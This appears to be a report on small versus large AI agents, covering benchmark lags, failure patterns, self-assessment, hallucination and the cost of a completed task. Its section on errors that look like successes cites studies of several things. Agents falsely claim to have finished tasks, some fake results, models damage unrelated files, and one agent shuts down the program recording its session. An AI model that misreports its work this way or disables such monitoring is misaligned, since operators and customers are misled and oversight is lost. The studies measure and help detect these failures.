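On AgentFloor, doubling GPT-5's step limit in the top two tiers raised its success on one purchasing task from 1 run in 9 to 4 in 9, but GPT-5 didn't use the extra steps on the other nine tasks. A generous limit shows whether a model can do the work, but an operator who pays for each message or needs an answer within a minute should test with the limit the agent will have in use.

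### What training for the test does

Cloutier and colleagues warned about training for public benchmarks, which raises a model's score more than its ability on other work. This can also happen by accident, when training text collected from the internet includes the benchmark questions. CTI-REALM's tasks and answers are public, so a developer could have trained on them, and readers couldn't tell from the scores alone.

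The scoring rules show how such training could raise a model's score. One stage tests whether the agent identifies the attacker's techniques. The benchmark gives credit for a correct technique anywhere in the agent's output and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so a model that lists many will tend to score well. Garg and colleagues instead scored only the techniques attached to the rule the agent finally submitted, which better reflects what a security team would use. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.73 to 0.63, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.43 to 0.74, putting it ahead. This reversal is not evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen on the benchmark.

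### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one gaming GPU lagged frontier models by 6 to 12 months. It fitted one trend line to the top scores of models small enough for such a card and another to the scores of frontier models, then measured how many months apart the lines were. The size limit was 28 billion parameters for one generation of card and 40 billion for the next.

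The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on an index that includes both tests, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. These benchmarks mostly test question answering, so the lags may not hold for agent tasks. The estimate also allows for only 8,000 tokens of context, while the device-control prompt in the home-automation study averaged 28,000. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

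In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025. The figure covers open models of any size, and the best of them need far more memory than one graphics card has, so it doesn't mean that small models have cut their lag from 6–12 months to four.

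The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months in August.

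In 2026, open models of any size were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Training for public tests probably accounts for part of the difference. Faults at outside hosting companies may also contribute, because evaluators often use these companies instead of the developer's own service to keep their questions secret.

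A firm's own work is like a private benchmark because developers are unlikely to have trained on it. Until a firm has tested a model on that work, it is safer to rely on the longer estimates of the lag, and a model small enough to run on one graphics card is likely to be even further behind.

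## How the errors of small and large models differ

When used as agents, small and large models make mostly the same kinds of mistakes, but small models make them more often. The mix of mistakes also changes with ability. Weaker models more often fail in ways software can detect, such as repeating a step until they reach a limit or calling a tool that doesn't exist. Stronger models more often finish with a wrong or incomplete result. Small models are also worse at recognising whether an attempt has succeeded, so operators have a greater need to check their results separately.

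Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether small and large models make different errors. In AgentFloor's hardest tier, a small and a large model failed in different ways, but a study of command-line agents found the same main faults in models of both sizes.

### AgentFloor's failure types

In AgentFloor, a program gives each failed run one label. The table shows the results for the top tier, which tests long plans.

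| Outcome | Gemma 4 26B (125 runs) | GPT-5 (49 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 0% | 10% |
| Called a tool that doesn't exist | 36% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 41% | 8% |
| Gave up after at least two successful tool calls | 23% | 39% |
| Stopped after one tool call or none | 0% | 24% |
| Completed only part of the task | 0% | 18% |

The program checks for these faults in a fixed order, starting with invented tools, and records only the first one it finds. A run in which Gemma invented a tool and then ran out of steps is therefore counted only under invented tools. Gemma ran out of steps in at least 41% of its runs, and possibly as many as 77%.

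AgentFloor also fails any run in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, even if the model recovers. A working harness could return an error listing the real tools and let the model try again, and some of these runs might then succeed. GPT-5's failures are harder for a harness to catch, because an agent that stops early may look like one that has finished.

Karmakar and Chatterjee think these differences explain why prompt changes helped some models and not others. The instruction to call the submission tool helped Ministral 3 8B because the model had already found the right answer but written it as ordinary text. It didn't help the other four models because they failed before they had anything to submit. The instruction to plan first backfired on Ministral because the model obeyed the rule against calling tools while planning, then wrote an answer and stopped.

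The same setting can have opposite effects on different sizes of model, even within one family. On tasks with two linked calls, turning off Qwen3's reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points and the 14-billion model's by 12, but raised the 32-billion model's by 12. Operators who switch to another size of the same model should therefore retest their prompts and settings.

### The same faults in terminal tasks

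In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied agents that type commands into a terminal, for example to configure a server or repair a program. The two small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Ai2 trained further on terminal tasks. The large model was GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, with 744 billion parameters.

GLM-5.2 is itself open-weight, so the study measures the combined effect of differences in size and training, not the difference between open and closed models. GLM-5.2 completed 62.3% of tasks in one attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder of the study's two benchmarks, while the best system on the public leaderboard reached 87.4%. The gap between a small model and the best closed one is therefore probably wider than the gaps reported here.

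GPT-5 checked a sample of each model's failed runs for each fault on a list. The most frequent faults in all three models included repeating a step that had not helped, disobeying the task's instructions and checking the work inadequately. These three faults were more common in the small models' failed runs than in GLM-5.2's. The small models failed more often, and their typical failure also contained more faults. Continuing past a sensible stopping point was about equally common in small and large models.

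### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies mostly measure different things. AgentFloor records how a run ended, and *Blind Spots* records what went wrong during it. If a model repeated one search until it reached the step limit, AgentFloor would label the run "ran out of steps" and *Blind Spots* would label it "step repetition". Because AgentFloor allows only one label per run, two models with the same faults in different proportions can look quite different.

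The tasks and models differ too. AgentFloor offers eight named tools, whereas a terminal agent does most of its work through a single tool that runs commands, so it has fewer chances to call a tool that doesn't exist. AgentFloor's detailed comparison covers only one small model and one large one on five tasks, so stopping early may be specific to GPT-5.

Failure labels are also uncertain. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two experienced people independently labelled 200 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model calibrated for the job reached only 0.51 against the human labels. Suvarna and colleagues don't report a human check of GPT-5's labels. One cause can also lead to several labels. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a small model sent malformed requests, failed to log in and got stuck in loops. The paper often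 traced all three errors to the model's failure to read the documentation first.

A better test applies the same labels to many models. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,600 office tasks involving files, spreadsheets, email and calendars, in seven languages. To succeed, an agent had to do the job and leave every unrelated file unchanged. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published success rates.

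| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that hit the step limit | Malformed actions per task | Correct results that came with damage to another file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 49.2% | 10% | 0.40 | 17% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 48.8% | 17% | 0.60 | 19% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.0% | 19% | 0.75 | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1% | 34% | 2.60 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 52% | 4.50 | 50% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11.6% | 55% | 4.80 | 51% |
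| EuroLLM 9B | 10.8% | 58% | 5.10 | 50% |

Every model made every kind of error, but the stronger models most often failed by producing wrong results and the three smallest by hitting the step limit. Raising the limit from 30 to 50 steps improved no model by as much as two percentage points, because the agents spent the extra steps rereading files and making useless edits.

Ability predicts the mix of errors better than size does. Qwen3 32B had nearly the same error profile as GPT-5. Llama 3.3 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen, but it hit the step limit nearly twice as often and made over three times as many malformed actions. The small models here are old by late 2026, so a newer 9-billion-parameter model would probably make fewer formatting errors.

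Other studies report a similar shift. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models. The stronger ones mostly failed by leaving out a required tool call, such as checking for conflicts before adding a calendar event, while the weaker ones more often picked the wrong tool or repeated a bad call. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models rarely called tools that didn't exist, though all the models tested had some calls fail. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), poor planning or failure to deliver the required file in time accounted for about 39% of sampled failures for Qwen and Gemma models run locally, and 16% for models behind commercial services.

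*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on research agents, argues that choosing a different model changes where failures occur without making them less frequent. WorldBench's results contradict this as a general rule, since the best models failed about half the tasks and the smallest failed nearly nine in ten.

### What repeated attempts can fix

Suvarna and colleagues then gave each model 32 attempts at every task to find out how much of the gap comes from tasks a small model can't do at all, and how much from tasks it does unreliably. The table shows the results on OpenThoughts-TBLite, the easier benchmark, which has 100 tasks.

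| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt (pass@1) | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| At least one success in 32 attempts (pass@32) | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Share of the available gain recovered by choosing among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts | 28% | 31% | 53% |
| Overestimate of its own success rate | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |

If an agent completes a task 10% of the time, the chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.9³², or about 3%, so its pass@32 on that task is about 97%. An agent can therefore have a high pass@32 even if it fails 90% of its attempts.

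The gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 fell from 17.7 points with one attempt to 8.0 with 32. Part of that narrowing is inevitable, because GLM-5.2 started at 73% and had less room to improve than Tmax-9B, which started at 55%. However, Tmax-9B's failure rate rose relative to GLM-5.2's, from 1.65 times as high with one attempt (44.9% against 27.2%) to twice as high with 32 (16% against 8%).

The initial gap is also uncertain. In a separate comparison with the same harness, GLM-5.2 averaged 79.7% over three trials, which would put it about 25 points ahead of Tmax-9B. Its lead ranged from 18 to 37 points across the four harnesses in that comparison. The lead was widest in the harness where models send keystrokes to a live terminal, in which Tmax-9B had its lowest score and GLM-5.2 had its highest.

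Ai2's extra training raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate in one attempt by 13 points on these tasks, but didn't raise its success rate within 32 attempts. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. On the harder benchmark, the trained model, Tmax-9B, did better than Qwen3.5-9B by both measures.

In these experiments, every attempt started in a fresh copy of the computer, and the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts. A business can use this method when an agent writes a program, since it can run each version against the same tests and discard the failures. The method doesn't work for actions such as issuing a refund, because the business can't have an agent do that 32 times and keep only the best attempt.

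### Recognising a successful attempt

Without automatic tests, there has to be another way to choose among the attempts. Suvarna and colleagues had each model read the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and rate how likely each attempt was to have succeeded, from 0 to 1. They kept the highest-scoring attempt.

Choosing an attempt at random would succeed 42.0% of the time, and choosing perfectly would succeed 85.0% of the time, a gap of 43 points. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54.2% of the time, which recovers 12.2 points, or 28% of the gap. Tmax-9B recovered 31% and GLM-5.2 recovered 53%. On one task where only one of 32 attempts had worked, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, so its choice was no better than a random pick. GLM-5.2 found the successful attempt.

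A large model can improve a small one's results by choosing among its attempts, but the benefit has limits. When GLM-5.2 chose among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, its choices succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% when it attempted each task once itself. If it chose among Tmax-9B's attempts instead, its choices would succeed about 76% of the time, roughly as often as its own attempts.

The small models' disadvantage also depends on what they are judging. When the models judged attempts by GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the small ones recovered 44% and 47% of the available gain, and GLM-5.2 itself recovered 52%. In all these tests the judges could only read logs, some shortened to fit. A small model might do better if it could run its own tests on the finished work, but Suvarna and colleagues leave that for later research.

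Large models can also fail to recognize which of their attempts at a task worked. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study of ten leading agents in which extra attempts didn't reliably help, partly for this reason.

### Predicting success before starting

A mixed system could ask the small model how likely it is to complete each request, and send those with low estimates to a large model. This works only if the estimates are accurate. Suvarna and colleagues showed each model a task description and asked it to estimate its chance of success before it took any action. All three models overestimated their success rates, GLM-5.2 by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, each model's overestimate was 2 or 3 points larger. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success on one task that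 it failed in all 32 attempts.

The Brier score measures how good such estimates are. It is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. If a model predicts 80% for each of ten tasks and completes five, the squared difference is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each success and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each failure, so the score is 0.34. If the model had predicted 50% every time, it would have scored 0.25.

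On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's estimates of its own success scored 0.21 and the small models' scored between 0.30 and 0.40, where lower is better. The small models' estimates were worse than answering 50% to every question. Even GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than a fixed guess of 73%, its average success rate, which would have scored 0.20. An operator deciding where to send requests would do better to use each model's measured success rate on each type of task than the model's own estimates.

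### Factual errors and declining to answer

Larger models can store more facts, but how often a model makes something up also depends on whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Models of similar size differ widely in this. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time. Llama declined to answer about half of the rest and made something up in 30% of all cases, while Gemma almost never declined and made something up in 59%.

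A model is less useful if it declines to answer too often. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions, while two closed models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each declined about half. A small open model can therefore be as cautious as large or closed ones, and caution probably depends more on training than on size.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that don't exist. Gemma 3 described them as if they were real 73.3% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only 7.3% of the time. Models that often declined these questions also tended to decline questions about real things. The models made errors 33.4% of the time when asked what a term meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. An agent that looks up unfamiliar product names could first ask whether the product exists or, better still, search a catalogue.

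As with the terminal tasks, a small model may be able to answer a question correctly but usually get it wrong. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) put the same questions to small models many times and kept those that each model answered correctly only some of the time. On these questions, 81% of answers were wrong on average, from 66% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 to 88% for Mistral 7B. A user who asks such a question once will therefore usually get a wrong answer.

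These studies mostly used models that are old by late 2026, so the rates don't describe current ones. They are better evidence that deployers should test models on both questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Such errors matter less for an invoice agent, which copies facts from the document it is given, than for a health worker's assistant that answers from memory.

### Errors that look like successes

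Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a month. One model fails on 100 and reports every failure, so staff take over those cases. Another fails on 60 but reports only 30, and the other 30 customers receive a message that their money is on its way. The second model leaves less work for staff, but the shop will believe it succeeded 97% of the time. Staff would have to check all 970 cases that look complete to find the 30 customers still waiting.

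An undetected error does an owner more harm than a visible one, which can prompt a retry or a handoff to a larger model or a person. Later work may build on the undetected error. If the owner trains a small model on the agent's logs, the false refunds also become examples for it to imitate.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents in simulated customer service claimed success on tasks they had failed. They did so in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. The rate was 3% in telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, although other differences between the tasks may also have contributed. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%.

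That part of the study covered only large models, so it doesn't show whether small ones make more false claims. A model that is poor at recognising success seems likely to make more of them, but the wide range among large models suggests that training also matters a great deal.

WorldBench gives more direct evidence on how size affects a related problem, changing or deleting files that should be left alone. The smallest models did this in about half of the cases where they produced the right result, and the three best models did it in under a fifth. The strongest model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made this error in an Italian task where it had to mark a building permit case as expired in the current year's register. It first wrote the change into an old copy, then found the right file and made the change there. Anyone who checked only the current register would have found nothing wrong.

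Agents are also poor at noticing when a tool gives them bad information. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models by introducing faults into their tools. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool worked properly. The study didn't compare models by size.

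Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but the two models tested with it did no better at noticing faults. A prompt may not help a model spot a wrong number, but it can apparently make the model report a failure it has seen. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks in which a tool had clearly failed, and found that they claimed success in 22.8% of their replies. A plain instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and a policy with a fixed structure for reporting evidence cut it to 0.8%.

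Outside checks help with both problems. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that programming agents overlooked their errors in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests exposed the mistakes. Agents that operated a computer through its screen usually noticed their errors, yet solved only 19% of their tasks, because they got less feedback on whether a correction had worked. Some agents faked results, most often in open-ended tasks with no automatic check. Tests also miss damage outside the task. In one run, an agent shut down the program recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

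Checking with another language model is less reliable. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and the models tended to rate an agent as successful when its closing message was confident. If a shop reviewed one conversation in ten, using the best judge to choose which ones, it would find 13% of the false successes. With a simple statistical program that looks for certain words and phrases, it would find 72%. However, half of the conversations the program flagged would be false alarms, and it would need new examples for each kind of business.

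When a task is supposed to change a database, ordinary code can check whether the change was made. In a second set of tests, using simulated personal apps, Advani found that agents often read information, changed nothing and then reported success. The shop's harness can catch the same error by checking for a matching payment before the agent tells a customer the refund has gone through.

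## What a completed task costs

Model providers charge by the token, but a model with a low token price may still cost a business more per finished task if it uses more tokens, fails more often or leaves more errors for staff to correct. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5-nano had the lowest price per token but averaged 78 model calls and 144 minutes per task. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open-weight model, averaged 56 calls and 47 minutes.

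Most of an agent's bill is for input tokens, because the harness sends the accumulated context back to the model at every step. Agents also tend to use more input when they do worse. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found lower success rates on coding problems that used more input tokens. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

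Cutting tokens doesn't always lower costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing text. It also cites a comparison in which the cost per accepted software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model.

### The cost formula

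A better measure than the price of a token is

cost per completed task = cost per run ÷ success rate + checking + repair

The cost per run is an average over all runs, including failures. If a run costs 2 cents and half the runs succeed, each success costs 4 cents. Checking means finding out whether a run worked, and repair means correcting errors the check missed.

Averaging the cost of only the successful runs underestimates the cost of a completed task. Suppose 60% of runs succeed and a failed run costs 2.2 times as much as a successful one, roughly the ratio of input tokens above. With failed runs included, each completed task then costs about 2.5 times as much as a single successful run.

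Dividing by the success rate shows what the owner spends per success, but enough retries won't necessarily complete every task, because a model may fail the same one each time. A failed attempt can also do harm. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks and found that many failed attempts ended normally after changing a record. Someone would have to undo those changes before retrying.

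Having a person check the output usually costs far more than running the model. An employee who earns $30 an hour and spends a minute checking each run adds 50 cents per run. At a 60% success rate, that comes to 83 cents per completed task, compared with a few cents or less for the model in the examples below. A slightly more reliable model can then lower the total cost even if its runs cost 15 times as much.

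### AgentFloor's costs and their assumptions

Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated each model's cost per passed task on AgentFloor, the benchmark of short tool-using tasks. They counted a Mac Studio at $0.50 an hour, which spreads its purchase price over time, and a rented GPU at $0.50 to $2.50 an hour, depending on the size of the model. For GPT-5 they used the April 2026 list prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

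| Model | Tasks passed | Seconds per run | Cost per pass on a Mac | Cost per pass on a rented GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 3B | 40.0% | 1.3 | $0.00046 | $0.00046 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44.0% | 11.0 | $0.0035 | $0.0035 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 55.2% | 3.9 | $0.00098 | $0.0030 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.9% | 9.6 | $0.0022 | $0.011 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.1% | 43.2 | $0.012 | $0.062 |
| GPT-5 (service) | 59.9% | 24.4 | $0.0327 | $0.0327 |

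Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5 passed the same share of tasks, but each passed task cost $0.0022 with Gemma on the Mac and $0.0327 with GPT-5, about 15 times as much. With Gemma on a rented GPU at $2.50 an hour, GPT-5 costs about three times as much per passed task.

A smaller model isn't always cheaper. Qwen3.5 2B cost more per completed task than Gemma 4 26B, which has 13 times as many parameters, because the smaller model's runs took longer and failed more often. Qwen3 32B reasoned at length before answering, and on a rented GPU it cost nearly twice as much as GPT-5. Granite 4 3B was the cheapest, at about a seventieth of GPT-5's cost, but it failed to complete 60% of the tasks, and the user would need another way to do them.

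The gap is probably more than threefold for a busy rented GPU. The published cost is the GPU's hourly price multiplied by 9.6 seconds, the time a run took on the Mac. A data-centre GPU should finish sooner and could serve several requests at once.

A larger problem is that both calculations count only the time the model is working, while the owner of a Mac also pays for idle time. At $0.50 an hour, the Mac costs as much as 25 GPT-5 runs at $0.020 each, so it is cheaper only if it handles more than 25 runs an hour around the clock. A GPU rented continuously at $2.50 an hour would have to handle more than 125.

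If each of the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly invoices costs as much to process as an AgentFloor run, GPT-5 would cost $40 a month. A Mac bought for this job alone would cost $365 a month at the same hourly rate, and a rented GPU left on all month would cost $1,825. The small model would still be cheaper on a computer the wholesaler already owns, or on a hosted service that charges by the token. None of these figures includes the time spent setting up the model.

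### Cheap closed models

Closed models newer than GPT-5 complicate the comparison. Garg and colleagues calculated the total cost of each model's calls, at list prices, for the 50 tasks in their security benchmark.

| Model | Score | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 0.69 | $50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.68 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 0.68 | at least $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 0.55 | at least $0.28 |
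| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | $0.70 |

Qwen3.8-27B cost far less than Claude Opus 5 but about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two GPT-5.6 figures are minimums because Garg and colleagues found no published price for OpenAI's cached input and counted it as free. The open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored highest of all 26 models, at 0.74, and cost $2. The most expensive run with complete prices cost 98 times as much as the cheapest, while the best score was only 2.8 times the worst, so a buyer can't judge quality from price.

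Li and colleagues calculated the cost per successful attempt, including the money spent on failures. It was $0.127 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.131 for GPT-5.4 and $0.475 for Claude Opus 5. Opus succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, only slightly more than GPT-5.4's 65.4%. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7%, so each attempt with it would have to cost less than $0.066 to beat GPT-5.6 Sol on cost per success.

### What routing saves and what one error costs

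Suppose a routing system tries the small model first and passes the task to the large one if a check rejects the result. A small attempt costs $0.0013 and a large one $0.020, the costs per run of Gemma 4 26B on the Mac and of GPT-5. If the check accepts 60% of the small model's results, the average cost is

$0.0013 + 0.4 × $0.020 = $0.0093

Using the large model for everything would cost $0.020, so routing saves $0.0107 per task, or $1.07 per hundred tasks.

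Now suppose an undetected error costs $1 to repair, which would pay for two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. About one extra error per hundred tasks is enough to remove the whole saving. Only extra errors count, because the large model would also have made some. In general, the system breaks even when

extra errors per task = (share accepted × cost of a large attempt − cost of a small attempt) ÷ cost of repairing an error

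Whether routing saves money depends heavily on how results are checked. Small models are bad at assessing their own results, so they shouldn't decide which ones to accept. Suppose that 60 of 100 small-model attempts are right, and that the check accepts all of these along with a tenth of the 40 wrong ones. Calling the large model less often then saves $1.15, but repairing the four wrong results that get through costs $4. Routing would lose money unless the large model would also have made most of these errors and they would have gone unnoticed.

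The check must also cost almost nothing. The $0.0107 saving covers only about 1.3 seconds of work by an employee paid $30 an hour, so having a person check the results would use it up. Code can do the check within that budget, for example by comparing an invoice total with the sum of its lines.

On more expensive tasks, routing can add more errors before it stops saving money. Claude Opus 5 cost about 32 cents per attempt in the tests by Li and colleagues. If a small model could attempt the same task for 2 cents and produce an acceptable result half the time, routing would save about 14 cents per task. Fourteen extra errors per hundred tasks, at $1 each, would cancel that saving. However, a wrong insurance payment or a lost booking may cost far more than $1.

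### When owned hardware pays for itself

For a company that buys its own hardware, the simplest test is how long the purchase takes to pay for itself:

months to break even = purchase cost ÷ (monthly service bill avoided − monthly running cost)

If the running cost is higher than the bill avoided, the purchase never pays for itself.

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) applied this test to nine open-weight models in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. One was EXAONE 4.0 32B, which they put on a $2,000 gaming graphics card. If the card is busy throughout working hours, it can generate about 127 million tokens a month. At the prices and token mix they used, the same amount would cost about $897 with GPT-5, while electricity for the card costs about $14. The card therefore pays for itself in $2,000 ÷ ($897 − $14), or 2.3 months. Compared with the more expensive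 Claude 4 Opus, the card pays for itself in nine days.

Few small firms would keep the card that busy. Pan and colleagues recommend such models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but give break-even times for nearly 13 times that volume. At 10 million tokens a month, a firm avoids a bill of only about $71 a month, and the card takes about 29 months to pay for itself. If an engineer who costs $50 an hour spends one hour a month maintaining the card, that takes more than eight years. At two hours a month, the firm never recovers the cost of the card.

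The calculation favours owned hardware in other ways too. It includes the price of the graphics card but not the rest of the computer, and it omits staff and maintenance, which Pan and colleagues leave for future work. At 8 bits per parameter, EXAONE's weights would fill the card's 32 GB and leave no room for the key-value cache. The calculation also assumes that two thirds of the tokens are output, which costs eight times as much as input on GPT-5. Agents mostly use input tokens, so the savings from avoiding GPT-5's fees would be smaller for the same number of tokens.

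The choice of service matters as much as the choice of hardware. The nine-day and 2.3-month results are for the same card and the same open model, measured against different services. A firm should compare its own hardware with the cheapest service that does the job well enough, which may be a hosted copy of the model it plans to run.

### Two months of coding, in the cloud and on local hardware

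Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, compared Anthropic's hosted service with self-hosted models in real work at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron. For 28 days from 11 May 2026, a developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and then 4.8 through Anthropic's service. For the next 28 days, the same developer worked on the same software with GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, running on the company's own servers. GLM-5.2 is a large model that needed four data-centre GPUs even at about 4 bits per parameter, so the study tests self-hosting rather than small models.

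The researchers priced the four GPUs at $16 an hour, based on market rents. They calculated the cost for a developer who shares the hardware and pays for 160 hours, and for one who reserves it for all 672 hours of the period.

| Cost over 28 days | Claude | GLM, shared hardware | GLM, reserved hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service bill or GPU time | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, support staff and space | – | $893 | $893 |
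| Repair work | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |

Local hardware was 40% cheaper when shared and 44% more expensive when reserved for one person. The two options break even at about 405 hours, so the result depends mostly on whether colleagues use the GPUs the rest of the time.

Comparing prices per token would have made the wrong model look cheaper in the shared-hardware case. Claude cost $0.57 per million tokens and GLM $2.83, but Claude's bill was more than three times as high because its agent processed 17 times as many tokens. Nearly all of these were repeated context that Anthropic had cached and billed at a tenth of the normal input price. Without caching, Claude's bill would have been $77,059.

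The local set-up also produced more repair work. Fixes made up 74.9% of the changes saved to the project with GLM and 45.9% with Claude. The longest run of fixes was 58 with GLM and 18 with Claude. Peng and colleagues identified fixes by words such as "fix" and "bug" in the developer's notes. Many of the fixes they counted in the Claude period were maintenance of the testing system, so the true difference in quality may be larger.

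The estimated 40% saving from shared hardware is based on an assumed 15 minutes per fix and a developer cost of $35 an hour, a Taiwanese rate. At $100 an hour, the saving shrinks to about 11%, and above roughly $132 it disappears. At the Taiwanese rate, it would disappear if each fix took about 56 minutes. A 45% discount on Anthropic's list prices would also remove it.

Support staff cost only $30 per developer in the table because the researchers divided one engineer's monthly cost of $3,125 among about 100 developers. A firm with five developers would pay $625 per developer. For a firm with one developer, the engineer's pay would use up most of the saving, even if it shared the GPUs with other firms.

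The study doesn't give a purchase price for the hardware, but its other figures can be used in the break-even formula. Over 28 days, one developer avoids a bill of $8,785. Running costs and the extra repair work come to about $2,310, so the net saving is about $6,475. If the hardware cost $200,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would pay for itself in about two years and four months, or about 13 months with two equally heavy users. Few developers run up bills this large, so most firms would need many more users.

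The study followed one developer, who was also its first author and knew what was being tested. The coding software changed along with the model, and the developer always used the local model second. The difference in fixes therefore reflects the whole setup and may not be due to GLM itself.

Peng and colleagues also used the 613 changes from both periods to simulate routing work between Claude and GLM. Using Claude for everything had an estimated cost of $11,419, and 49% of changes were fixes. Sending only the largest changes to Claude and the rest to GLM lowered the cost to $8,412 but raised the share of fixes to 65%. Using GLM for everything cost $7,388, with 73% fixes. No mixture matched Claude's quality, because GLM needed more fixes even among the smallest changes. The simulation assumed that costs rise in proportion to the number of changes and that each model would keep its own rate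 of fixes when given the other's work.

### Falling prices

All these figures will date quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It estimates that this price has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the example of a graduate-level science test. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

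The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% per quarter, and the decline slows to 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer (the cost per run divided by the success rate) fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

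Falling prices help closed providers because customers who want to spend less can move to those providers' cheaper models. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that this makes open models less of a threat to frontier companies than they seem.

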